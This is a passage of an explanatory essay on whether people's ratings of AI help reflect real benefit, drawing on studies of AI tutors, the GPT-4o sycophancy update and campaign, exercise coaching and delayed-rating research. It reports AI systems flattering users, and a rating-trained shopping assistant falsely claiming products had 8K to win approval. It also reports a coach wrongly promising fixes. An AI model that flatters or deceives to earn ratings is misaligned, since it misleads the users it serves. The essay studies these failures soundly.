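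The users who stayed were often devoted to GPT-4o. One wrote on Reddit, "I owe my renewed will to live to GPT-4o." A petition to keep it collected more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people built their own versions. The campaign was still going in October 2026, when a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model so that others could run it, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026).

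Not everyone in the campaign had become attached to GPT-4o as a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of the campaign's posts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; some did both. Many of the rest fitted none of the study's categories. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts by subject and found 8,548 about people's experiences with GPT-4o. By subtraction, another 8,787 were about trust in OpenAI and its response.

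So some of the anger was about losing a tool without enough warning, and that complaint can be fair whether or not the tool was good for people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement that the newer models were less capable, but the posts about work don't fit that interpretation very well.

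Many of these users had used GPT-4o for months and still wanted it after trying its successors, so their approval can't easily be dismissed as a hasty thumbs-up. The April A/B test could not establish that approval would last. But lasting approval doesn't show that the model left them better off. People who had stopped using GPT-4o because it was bad for them had no reason to join a campaign to save it, and nobody compared the campaigners with similar people who had never used it. The person who credits GPT-4o with a renewed will to live may well be right, but counting posts can't show whether the model had that effect.

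The GPT-4o that the campaigners defended, and lost in 2026, was a version OpenAI had described as having "more balanced" behaviour. It wasn't the April update, which the company had withdrawn within days.

### What OpenAI says it aims for now

After the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to revise how it uses feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try new versions early and to give more weight to what expert testers notice.

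Under the commitment to block a launch, the experts' unease could have stopped the April update. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess because OpenAI did not explain how it would measure it. Asking people weeks later whether the advice worked out could catch some of the harm that a thumbs-up misses. But checking whether people keep coming back would count the most devoted GPT-4o users as a success, whether or not the model was good for them.

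When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it put more emphasis on choice. It said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people pick a friendly style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies. Letting people choose may be better than a default that flatters everyone, because a person who turns up the warmth at least knows that she has done so. But OpenAI is still changing its models to suit what users say they like.

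It is unclear whether sycophancy has fallen since. OpenAI's accounts include no scores for GPT-4o before or after the withdrawal. In the Reddit advice study, the experts preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which hints that GPT-5 flattered people less, at least on those questions.

Whether a model seems to have become more sycophantic can also depend on the test. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the rate at which SmolLM3 gave up correct answers under pressure fell from 66 percent at the first stage of training to 43 percent at the last. Over the same training, the share of its replies that sided with the user's stated opinions rose from 71 to 92 percent. Its developers could have accurately reported the first result and claimed that the model had become less sycophantic, or reported the second and claimed that it had become more so.

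## Help that was liked and worked, and help that worked but was liked less

Two experiments at Harvard, with some of the same researchers, compared ways of teaching physics. In one, students preferred the teaching that taught them more, and in the other they preferred the teaching that taught them less. If people always preferred the help that served them worse, a developer could still use ratings by releasing whichever assistant people liked less, but these results suggest that preferences aren't that consistent.

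### A physics tutor that students liked and learned from

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life-science majors. *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), published in the university's own Harvard Gazette, gives the preliminary results. The study compared the tutor with a class taught by "active learning", in which students work on the material together with an instructor's guidance. Miller described the course as already "very, very well taught".

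In the first week of the trial, one group came to class while the other worked through a parallel lesson at home with the tutor, and they swapped for a second lesson the next week. Because every student tried both, differences between keen and reluctant students can't explain the result.

Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The Gazette says the gain with the tutor was about double, which implies that students started at about 2.8. Students also reported significantly more engagement and motivation with the tutor. The Gazette's headline says that engagement doubled, but the article reports a doubling only for learning. A later paper, *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, adds that students with the tutor needed less time.

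Kestin's team built the tutor on OpenAI's GPT models, but unlike ordinary ChatGPT, it followed instructions they had written and refined for each lesson. They also vetted its personality and the quality of its feedback in advance. GPT Tutor was similarly customized but did no better than textbook practice in Turkey. Some of the difference in results may be because the Turkish students had just heard a teacher explain the topic and needed practice, while the Harvard students were meeting the material for the first time. Miller thinks the Harvard tutor's main advantage was that it suited students of different backgrounds, since in class the well prepared get bored and others can't keep up.

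Kestin taught the course and built the tutor, so he had a stake in the result. Students also used the tutor at home and at their own pace, while the classroom lesson moved at a fixed pace, so the AI may not be the only cause of the gain. The Gazette mentions no test weeks later. The doubled gain might have lasted, or it might have shrunk, as it did within a week for Middlebury undergraduates who used ChatGPT.

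### Students who learned more and felt they had learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared active classes with lectures among 149 students in introductory physics courses. Miller and Kestin had both worked on this earlier experiment, which did not involve AI.

The researchers randomly split the students between two rooms for two class meetings. One room had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, and the formats were reversed in the other room. Both formats used the same handouts, slides and worked solutions. In the lecture, an experienced instructor solved the example problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solution.

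At the end of each class, students rated four statements, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and one about wanting all their physics classes taught this way. They then took a 12-question test, written from a list of learning objectives by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lecture, but their ratings were 0.56 standard deviations lower. The average student in an active class outscored about 68 percent of those in the lecture, but rated the class more highly than only about 29 percent of them did. Differences this large would very rarely occur by chance. The four statements covered both satisfaction and perceived benefit, and students favoured the lecture on all of them.

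Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of the active class as a sign that they were learning badly, and mistook the smoothness of the lecture for understanding. Learners make the same mistake about desirable difficulties. The students also gave their ratings before the test, so they didn't yet know which questions they could answer.

Students took the test straight after class, so this experiment, like the Turkish one, doesn't show whether the learning lasted. The students' judgement may also improve with time. The researchers say students can discover the value of active classes over a whole course, and that instructors can speed this up by explaining it early.

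Other studies of active teaching have produced less striking results.

- *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77 percent in classes with little. The researchers had not assigned students to these classes, so the students may have differed from the start.
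- Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, had some groups of students take part in an experiment and analyse their own data, while others analysed ready-made data. The active workshop went with more knowledge and confidence but not with higher satisfaction. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire.
- *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found the reverse of the Harvard ratings. Medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because they had years more practice at judging their own learning.

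The students' enthusiasm for the AI tutor is a little harder to interpret because the tutor was compared with the kind of class that Harvard physics students had earlier rated below a lecture. Students could have found the tutor more engaging than that class and still preferred a good lecturer.

### What an average over 36 studies can settle

Results from one tutor in one course may not be typical. Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, pooled 36 studies, with 7,229 participants in total, that each compared university students who used generative AI with those who didn't. (This is a different team from the Fan and colleagues who studied essays written with ChatGPT.)

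The studies reported 132 results in all, and most reported several for the same students. Results from the same students, such as gains in critical thinking and in motivation, are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the average look more certain than it is. The researchers therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies.

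On average, students with AI did 0.50 standard deviations better, with a margin of error of 0.13 either way. That would put the average student with AI ahead of about 69 percent of those without. The gain hardly changed when the researchers dropped the weakest studies. Six earlier pooled analyses found learning gains of 0.39 to 0.86.

Like the pooled analysis by Deng and colleagues, these averages may mix tests taken with AI and tests taken without it. An average gain of 0.5 could mean that every study tested students without AI and found a gain of 0.5. It could also mean that half of the studies let students use AI in the final assessment and found a gain of 0.9, while the other half took it away and found 0.1. Fan and colleagues examined seven features that might explain why results differed, including the subject, the length of the course and the version of ChatGPT. They did not examine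 whether students had AI during the assessment or how long the assessment was delayed. They caution that doing a task better with AI need not mean durable learning.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) shows why the delay before a test matters. In the experiment, 274 online workers answered three algebra or statistics questions, did five practice problems, then answered the same three questions again. During practice, some could see worked solutions by ChatGPT, some could see hints by human tutors, and the rest could see only the final answers. Only the ChatGPT group improved significantly more than the answers-only group, though it did not differ significantly from the group with human hints. This is evidence that AI explanations can help. But the final test repeated questions people had seen minutes earlier,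 and the researchers had removed ChatGPT's faulty solutions, which they found on 32 percent of the problems they checked.

Another problem with the pooled average is that 88 of its 132 results came from students' ratings of themselves, 24 from experts' ratings and only 20 from standardised tests. Some of the self-ratings measured motivation or attitudes, which students are well placed to report. But at least 50 of them must have measured something else, such as critical thinking or understanding, and those are closer to measures of perceived benefit than of learning.

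The average gain was similar on self-ratings (0.51) and on tests (0.55), but this is weak evidence that students judge their own progress well, because the two averages largely describe different outcomes. Pooling different outcomes can also hide opposite effects. In the Harvard lectures, the active classes lowered students' ratings (−0.56) but raised their test scores (+0.46). An analyst who averaged the two effects would get −0.05 and might conclude that the classes made no difference.

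How the course was taught was the only feature that clearly mattered. The gain was largest, at 1.03, where students worked together, though this figure comes from only 11 results.

### Tools that people used for weeks

A rating after one session may reflect a tool's novelty, which wears off. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) followed 12 people who used an AI system over repeated sessions to write the openings of "Tweetorials", threads that explain a subject on Twitter. After the first session, they rated its usefulness at 5.82 out of 7 on average and the experience of writing with it at 5.72. The researchers suspected that such high scores might come from a first encounter with something "magical", but concluded that novelty was not the whole explanation. The sample was very small, and a lasting belief that a tool is useful does not establish that it helps.

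*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, because the researchers could compare what people thought with what they did. They recruited 54 adults who owned an Apple Watch and wanted to exercise more. Everyone used an exercise app for four weeks that let them plan their week, sent reminders and showed a garden that grew as they completed the plan. For 26 of them, chosen at random, the app also included Beebo, a coach built on a large language model, which discussed their goals, adjusted their plans and wrote their messages.

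| Change over four weeks | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity is good for one's health (1 to 5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity (1 to 5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Finding exercise enjoyable (1 to 5) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Share of people active for at least 150 minutes a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
| Rating of the app's usability (0 to 100) | −11.6 | −4.7 |

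The watches showed that, on average, people took 1,680 more steps a day and exercised for 13 more minutes than in the three months before the study. Both increases were statistically significant. The group without Beebo had somewhat larger gains on all four watch measures, and the group with Beebo kept up its activity somewhat better from week to week, but none of these differences between the groups was statistically significant.

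According to the paper's summary, people with Beebo reported "important shifts" in attitude. Jörke and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on the surveys because, with so many questions, some differences would have appeared by chance. The larger improvements in attitude are therefore suggestive at best. The researchers hope these improvements will lead to more exercise later, but only a longer study could show whether they do.

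Even the rise in activity doesn't prove that the app worked. All the participants had the app, they had volunteered, and the researchers paid them at least $126. The study also took place in May and June, so better weather may explain some of the extra steps.

People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group, and rated Beebo's advice more highly than the other group rated theirs. Yet in interviews, both groups mostly credited the plans, the reminders and the garden for getting them moving. Beebo's users may have liked its advice more and still been right that Beebo wasn't the main thing that helped.

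The exercisers' usability ratings of the app fell with use in both groups, and fell more with Beebo, which sometimes made mistakes when changing people's plans or wrongly claimed that it would fix a problem later. Unlike the Tweetorial writers, the exercisers lost some of their enthusiasm as the novelty wore off.

### AI help that people might like less

An AI counterpart to the Harvard lecture study would involve an assistant that makes people work harder, helps them more and gets lower ratings as a result. Students rated GPT Tutor, which made them do the work, above the tool that gave them answers, so it is not an example. The conscientious financial adviser comes closer. It seemed to help people choose better, but they were less willing to use it again.

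When Bloom's designers shortened Beebo's replies in early trials, people found it less empathetic and supportive. The designers kept the longer replies, although they cite research linking wordiness to poorer counselling. Over the four weeks, however, wordiness became a common complaint among users. Nobody tested whether shorter replies would have got people to exercise more.

An assistant can hold back and still be liked. According to Ziems and colleagues, the health experts Beebo's designers consulted said that a good coach stays "in the passenger seat" and helps clients find their own goals rather than telling them what to do. Beebo followed this approach, and most people liked being asked what they wanted. But its restraint often made things easier for users, whereas the Harvard instructors held back solutions so that students would struggle with the problems first. One user complained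 that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed, which no trainer "worth their fee" would do. Another said it was "talking me out of doing the work".

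## What the cases share, where they differ and what can be said for ratings

The table compares twelve of the cases. "No" under "Satisfaction rating" means researchers didn't ask people how they liked the help, though they may have asked how much people thought they had gained.

| Case | What people liked or believed | Satisfaction rating | Later measure | Delay | Comparison | Could they have noticed a loss? |
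|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students with GPT Base, Bastani and colleagues | Thought they had done as well as anyone | No | Exam without AI | Minutes | Textbook practice | No, they saw only their own marks |
| Fractions with GPT-5, Liu and colleagues | Mostly asked for answers | No | Problems without AI | Minutes | No assistant | Hardly |
| English reading lessons, Kreijkes and colleagues | Preferred a chatbot to taking notes | Yes | Surprise test | Three days | Taking notes | Perhaps, by comparing the two passages |
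| Experienced programmers, METR | Thought AI saved a fifth of their time | No | Time per job | None | Their own jobs without AI | Only by timing many jobs |
| Medical answers, Shekar and colleagues | Found inaccurate answers satisfying | Yes | None; physicians graded the text | None | Doctors' replies | Not without medical knowledge |
| Financial advisers, Takayanagi and colleagues | Preferred the cheerful adviser | Yes | Match with an expert's ranking | Same session | A more cautious adviser | Not without an expert |
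| One chat about a quarrel, Cheng and colleagues | Preferred the approving assistant | Yes | Willingness to make amends | Minutes | A disapproving assistant | Only by hearing another view |
| Three weeks of advice, Ibrahim and colleagues | Found the approving assistant more helpful | Yes | Satisfaction with social life | Up to three weeks | A neutral assistant | Unlikely, the fall was small |
| Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues | Gave risky conversations more thumbs-ups than usual | Yes | Regret voiced in the chat | Unknown | All rated conversations | Some did, after a message backfired |
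| GPT-4o update, OpenAI | Preferred the new version in a test | Yes | None | None | The previous version | Some noticed the flattery |
| Harvard physics classes, Deslauriers and colleagues | Preferred lectures | Yes | Test | Minutes | Active classes on the same material | Perhaps, from their test scores |
| Harvard AI tutor, Harvard Gazette | Felt more engaged | Engagement only | Test | Soon after the lesson | An active class | There was no loss |

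Most of these cases attracted attention because liking and benefit diverged, so the table can't show how often that happens.

A weakness of these cases is that only the English reading lessons and the three weeks of advice combined a satisfaction rating with an outcome that researchers measured in the same people days or weeks later. In the advice study, people reported that outcome themselves.

Three studies outside the table come close to this design. Middlebury undergraduates with ChatGPT enjoyed their session slightly more and did slightly better on a test a week later. Exercisers rated their AI coach's advice more highly than others rated theirs, but were no more active. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which some people talked to an assistant that sought a relationship with them and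 others to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking assistant improved mood by about 2.5 percentage points more, but that benefit shrank with repeated sessions, and people's psychological and social health was no better.

Two of these five studies found that people did worse with the help they preferred, one found that they probably did better, and two found no clear difference. Five studies are too few to support a general rule.

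Group averages also don't show whether the people who rate a method higher are the ones who do better with it. Suppose students who take notes rate the session 5 out of 10 and later score 60, while students with a chatbot rate it 7 and score 55. A developer who picked the better-liked method would pick the worse one. But if half of the chatbot users rated it 8 and scored 65, and the other half rated it 6 and scored 45, ratings within that group would be a good sign of who was doing well. Researchers have to compare each person's rating with their result to find this out, and the main findings here mostly compare averages.

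### Why a rating can miss the outcome

A rating can fail to reflect the outcome for four reasons. The outcome may not have happened yet, or the person may be unable to see an error. They may not know how they would have done without the help. Or they may want something now that conflicts with what they want later. Several of these can apply to the same case.

Many ratings come too early. The English students rated the chatbot before they knew there would be a test, and someone who likes a message drafted by Claude can't yet know how her sister will reply. Collecting ratings later solves this if the result has arrived and the person connects it with the help, but the wait may be long. Sharma and colleagues compare some users to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and only recognise it years later. Liu and colleagues worry that people could gradually lose persistence over years because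 each use of AI feels harmless, although their own experiments lasted about 15 minutes.

Waiting is less useful when people can't see the error. This is the main problem for the man taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, the readers of inaccurate medical answers and the people choosing shares. It also applies to the Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies and mostly went on believing in them. Past success is a poor guide too, because a model may do well on one task and fail on another that looks similar, as Bastani and colleagues point out. The man may eventually find out if his blood pressure rises and a doctor asks what he has been taking, but a pharmacist could have told him the same afternoon.

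The programmers and the students who practised fractions had a different difficulty, because they couldn't see how the same work would have gone without AI. Neither could the Turkish students or the people who talked to an approving assistant for three weeks. *Neural steering vectors* suggests that emotional conversations with AI may carry an "opportunity cost", meaning that people might have gained more by doing something else. People don't experience the alternative, so more time gives them no more evidence about it.

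Trying the alternative can help people judge what benefits them. After a test without AI, the Middlebury students who had used ChatGPT estimated its effect on their scores almost correctly. But most of the people who studied paintings by 12 artists still picked the worse way of learning after trying both and taking a test.

When people's present wishes conflict with their later ones, a rating may accurately record what they want now. In surveys summarised by Ren, students value the time AI saves them but also worry about overreliance and about independent learning losing its value. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of Claude users who consulted it about nearly everything and kept going back compulsively after saying they intended to act on their own. A rating given at the time and one given a month later might differ, and both would be sincere. Asking for the rating later changes which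 wish it records, but doesn't show that the earlier wish was a mistake.

Flattery can involve all four. A man who is told by an assistant that he was right to walk out of a wedding doesn't yet know what his sister will do, may not realise that the assistant is taking his side, hasn't heard a franker answer, and wants comfort now more than a difficult phone call.

### The case for trusting ratings

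A developer who overrules people's ratings has to rely on somebody else's judgement instead. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against this in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere for his own good are likely to get it wrong. Mill also thought a person's way of life has value because he chose it, even if someone else could have designed a better one.

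In a related argument from economics, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 describing consumers by what they choose, since nobody can observe their satisfaction directly. A woman who buys coffee when tea costs the same reveals that she prefers coffee. Many economists have since treated such choices as the best evidence of what makes people better off. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden criticises economists who try to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. He doubts that people have a consistent set of true preferences beneath their errors, and thinks economists should care about giving people the opportunity to get what they want.

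This second argument supports some kinds of feedback more than others. The programmers who turned down paid work because it meant doing half their tasks without AI gave something up, so an economist would take their choice more seriously than a thumbs-up, which requires no sacrifice.

A defender of ratings can also object that the outside measures depend on someone's judgement of what is good for people. One expert decided which shares suited an invented investor, and Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to apologise as the better outcome of a quarrel. Liu and colleagues want developers to aim for people's long-term abilities, but some people would rather have more free time.

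Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern, although their study is often read as evidence against ratings. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it means well. They don't think every lost skill is disempowering, and give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS.

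Finally, people can often see at once whether the help worked. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can check whether the column adds up, and someone who asks for a shorter email can read it. Claude conversations about software also seldom had much potential to disempower anyone. For help of this kind, a thumbs-up may be as good a measure of the result as any. It is less reliable for drawbacks that don't appear in the result, such as the extra time spent by the programmers in METR's study.

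### How well the defence fits the cases

A student who only wanted her homework done, and got it done, has no obvious reason to change her rating. Rismanchian told FutureEd that he was worried about "cognitive surrender" in writing, science and "everything". But letting AI do the word problems may be a sensible use of time for an adult taking one compulsory mathematics course for a history degree.

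The Turkish students may even have been right to like GPT Base if they only wanted a good grade. They gained 13.7 marks in practice and lost 5.4 in the exam, so if the two counted equally, a student's combined mark rose by about 4 points. It would have fallen only if the exam made up more than about 72 percent of the total.

The defence has two problems here. Mill excluded children from his argument, and the Turkish and English students were still at school. The Turkish students also seem not to have known about the exam loss. Others should respect a decision to knowingly give up five marks for an easier hour, but a student who thinks she has lost nothing hasn't made that decision.

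False beliefs weaken the economists' argument in the same way. If a programmer uses an AI tool because she thinks it saves her a fifth of her time, her choice shows that she likes saving time, but not that she would still use the tool if she knew it made her slower. She might keep using it because it is less tiring, but to find out, researchers would have to tell her that it slows her down and see what she does.

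Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suits the medical cases. Mill says that if a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, the man with the tablets doesn't want higher blood pressure, so counting the advice as bad despite his thumbs-up judges it by his own aim rather than by someone else's idea of benefit.

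Mill thought that when a danger is only possible, people should warn the person facing it and let him decide. Cheng and colleagues recommend something similar for flattery, with signals and education to make people aware of it, though they also want regulators to require tests before release. A warning would let someone who wants comfort keep the approving assistant. Telling people that an AI had written the approving reply didn't protect them, but that label didn't indicate that the reply was one-sided.

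Ratings are also a poor guide when the help affects people who don't give them, such as the friend left out of the weekend away. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less, because they were relying on it too much and needed to keep the skill to fly when it failed. A pilot's satisfaction with autopilot would be weak evidence against that advice, because passengers also depend on the pilot's skill.

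The hardest cases for either side are people who want to depend on AI less but keep using it more. Liu and colleagues imagine a mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions to coding problems. Eventually the mentor talks with the student about what learning involves. Most people would call that good mentoring, but the student presumably came to learn, while someone who opens a chatbot may only want working code.

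An assistant could ask whether a user wants to learn or just wants the answer. If a student says in September that she wants hints and no answers, an assistant that refuses her an answer in November is following her instruction, even if she gives it a thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutors like this would help more than marginally, because AI makes it so tempting for so many people to hand the work over.

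## Asking people again later

A mentor who stops giving a student solutions to coding problems may not learn for months whether this helped her. If he asks her then, she might say that she resented it at the time but is glad of it now, or that she spent a summer on exercises she never needed.

Her answer suggests a standard for AI help called retrospective endorsement. Help succeeds if the person later approves of having been helped that way, knowing what came of it. Being glad of the result is not enough. The philosopher Donald Van De Veer imagined a gang that knocks a traveller out, so that she misses a plane that later explodes. She can be glad she missed it and still object to being hit. Similarly, a man whose chatbot gives him the wrong departure time may miss a train that breaks down, but he has no reason to approve of being given the wrong time.

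### How much the later self knows

A person's later judgment of AI help is only as reliable as what they know by then, which may be very little or a great deal. A Turkish student who practised with GPT Base, the tool that gave out answers, could judge the help at three different times.

| When she judges | What she knows |
|---|---|
| A few days later, before her mark arrives | How the sessions felt, and what she has forgotten since |
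| Once she knows the outcome | That she got, say, 27 out of 100 in the exam |
| Once she also knows the comparison | That similar students who practised from textbooks averaged 32 |

The first of these gives her time to cool off but little new evidence. She learns more from the mark, but only the comparison gives her a reason to think the tool left her worse off.

The comparison has to come from a control group, so she can learn only how much worse off the tool left students like her on average. Her own loss may have been larger or smaller. People can therefore give the best-informed retrospective endorsement only if someone has run an experiment.

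Her verdict doesn't have to follow from the comparison either. If she decides the easier evenings were worth the lost marks, the help succeeded by this standard.

### Why the later self is a good judge

This standard leaves the judgement to the person who got the help. Researchers don't have to decide whether apologising is the better way to end a quarrel, or whether a history student should care about algebra. The man who walked out of his sister's wedding can say, some weeks later, whether he is glad he listened to a chatbot that took his side.

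Ratings collected later can also reflect the consequences of the help, which a thumbs-up usually can't. John Stuart Mill's defence of individual judgement fits these later ratings better than ratings given on the spot. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin points out that Mill allowed exceptions to the rule that people know their own interests best, including one for decisions that bind a person far into the future. Mill thought we should presume in favour of someone's judgement only when it rests on actual experience, and not when they formed it before that experience and can't reverse it later.

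### Consent after the fact

Dworkin asked when anyone may interfere with a person's liberty for that person's own good. He suggested that a parent's restrictions are a kind of wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. He was more cautious about adults, and relied mainly on the protections that fully rational people would agree to in advance, much as they buy insurance.

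Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noticed that Dworkin had not followed up the idea. She based her own theory on actual consent, given either before or after the interference. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter also counted people who were merely disposed to consent, either if asked or once given a relevant piece of information. The last case resembles that of the student who changes her mind when she hears how her classmates did.

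Critics objected that consent can't apply retroactively, and that a person may die before giving it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that similar problems affect consent given beforehand. A surgeon can act on good evidence that a patient agreed and be wrong, just as someone can act on a reasonable expectation of later consent that never comes. Similarly, a company that releases an assistant has to act on a prediction of what users will think in a month.

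Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. He argues that consenting to something only means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. For example, a graduate student cited an unpublished draft of his and then asked permission. Chwang had never wanted the citation, but he didn't mind it. Retrospective endorsement has to mean more than this, because a student may not mind that a tutor gave her the answers and still think she learned nothing.

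Most AI help also needs no such justification, since answering a question doesn't restrict anyone's liberty. The old debate is more relevant when an assistant withholds something the person asked for, as the Turkish school's other tool, GPT Tutor, did. If the person later approved, that would be some evidence that the refusal was right.

Anthropic uses a related idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Claude has to guess during the conversation what the person would endorse, and this test doesn't require anyone to ask them later.

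### Two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a Chrome extension that prompts people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about any of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework. If an email on the same subject later appears in the person's Gmail account, and its wording overlaps enough with the conversation, the extension shows the conversation again and prompts the person for a second rating.

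Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it captured 182 of their conversations. They rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart, on a five-point scale. Roughly two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework. The table shows how the paired ratings changed.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
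| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a shift at least this large if people's views had not really moved. Researchers conventionally look for a value under 0.05, and only the shift in trust met that threshold. But with five separate tests, the chance that at least one meets it by luck is up to about 23 percent.

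The ratings also come from only eight people. If 29 independent ratings had all moved in the same direction, the p-value would be tiny. A value of 0.068 makes sense if the test compared people rather than conversations and only about four of the eight had changed their minds about clarity. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the fall in trust is not a reliable estimate of how much ratings drop in general.

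The interviews are more useful for understanding why someone might revise a rating. One participant told her colleagues with complete confidence about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, and a colleague told her that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe from a chatbot that had looked fine, but she needed help from YouTube and was disappointed with the meal, although she had not rated that conversation. Some views improved, as when a participant who had discussed a school project with a chatbot read several papers and then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy.

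BITE can't detect whether anyone acted on the advice. An email only suggests that something related may have happened, so many of the second ratings may be delayed ratings that don't reflect any outcome. The researchers add that they can't tell better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one should have seen a result coming. The repeated surveys may also have changed the participants. One said that answering them had made her notice how readily the chatbots affirmed her.

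### Training on simulated outcomes

To train an assistant on later ratings, a company would have to wait for them, and might have to let some people act on bad advice to find out that it was bad. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), propose simulating the consequences instead.

In ordinary training, a rater has to predict whether the advice will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Suppose a man wants an 8K television and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, he buys nothing, which counts as 0. If it falsely claims that one of the sets has 8K, he expects a purchase worth 1 and ends up with one worth −1. A rating given straight after the chat therefore favors the lie, while one given after he opens the box favors the truth.

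Liang and colleagues put this more generally. Ordinary feedback rewards the assistant according to how much the person expects, after the conversation, to get out of the decision. Hindsight feedback rewards it according to the average outcome a separate simulator predicts. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's view, the assistant gains nothing by raising the person's hopes.

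The training has four steps.

1. A language model plays a customer, who has one requirement and asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see each product's price and features, and the customer has to ask.
2. The simulated customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The simulator reveals what happened, for example that the television does not have 8K.
4. The simulated customer, now knowing this, compares two such encounters and picks the better service. Those choices train the assistant, either through a preference model or directly.

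The researchers trained two small Meta models this way, and trained others on choices made before the outcome was known. They used 10,000 training comparisons each for advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the customer's requirement. Otherwise its score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable set cost $400 scored 0.8.

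During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while customers' real results fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. During training on simulated outcomes, both rose. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K, but the assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two did. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping assistants on 200 people. Each person got a product requirement, questioned one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

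| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings showed no clear difference between the two assistants, although one regularly misled people. The second ratings differed by far too much to be explained by chance. This is the best evidence here that asking people again, once they know the outcome, can reveal problems that their first ratings miss.

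However, shopping for a television with one stated requirement is about as favourable a case for asking people again as anyone could design. The outcome is a single, undisputed fact that buyers learn at once. The products were imaginary, and the researchers had supplied the requirement. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase still did not know it when they gave their second rating. Buyers who had overpaid did not find out either.

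A quarrel is much harder to simulate. The assistant will learn from the simulator's mistakes, though Liang and colleagues argue that these do little harm because the assistant can't exploit them by distorting what people expect. For example, a simulator that assumes most family quarrels end on their own would reward an assistant for telling the man not to ring his sister. The researchers accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

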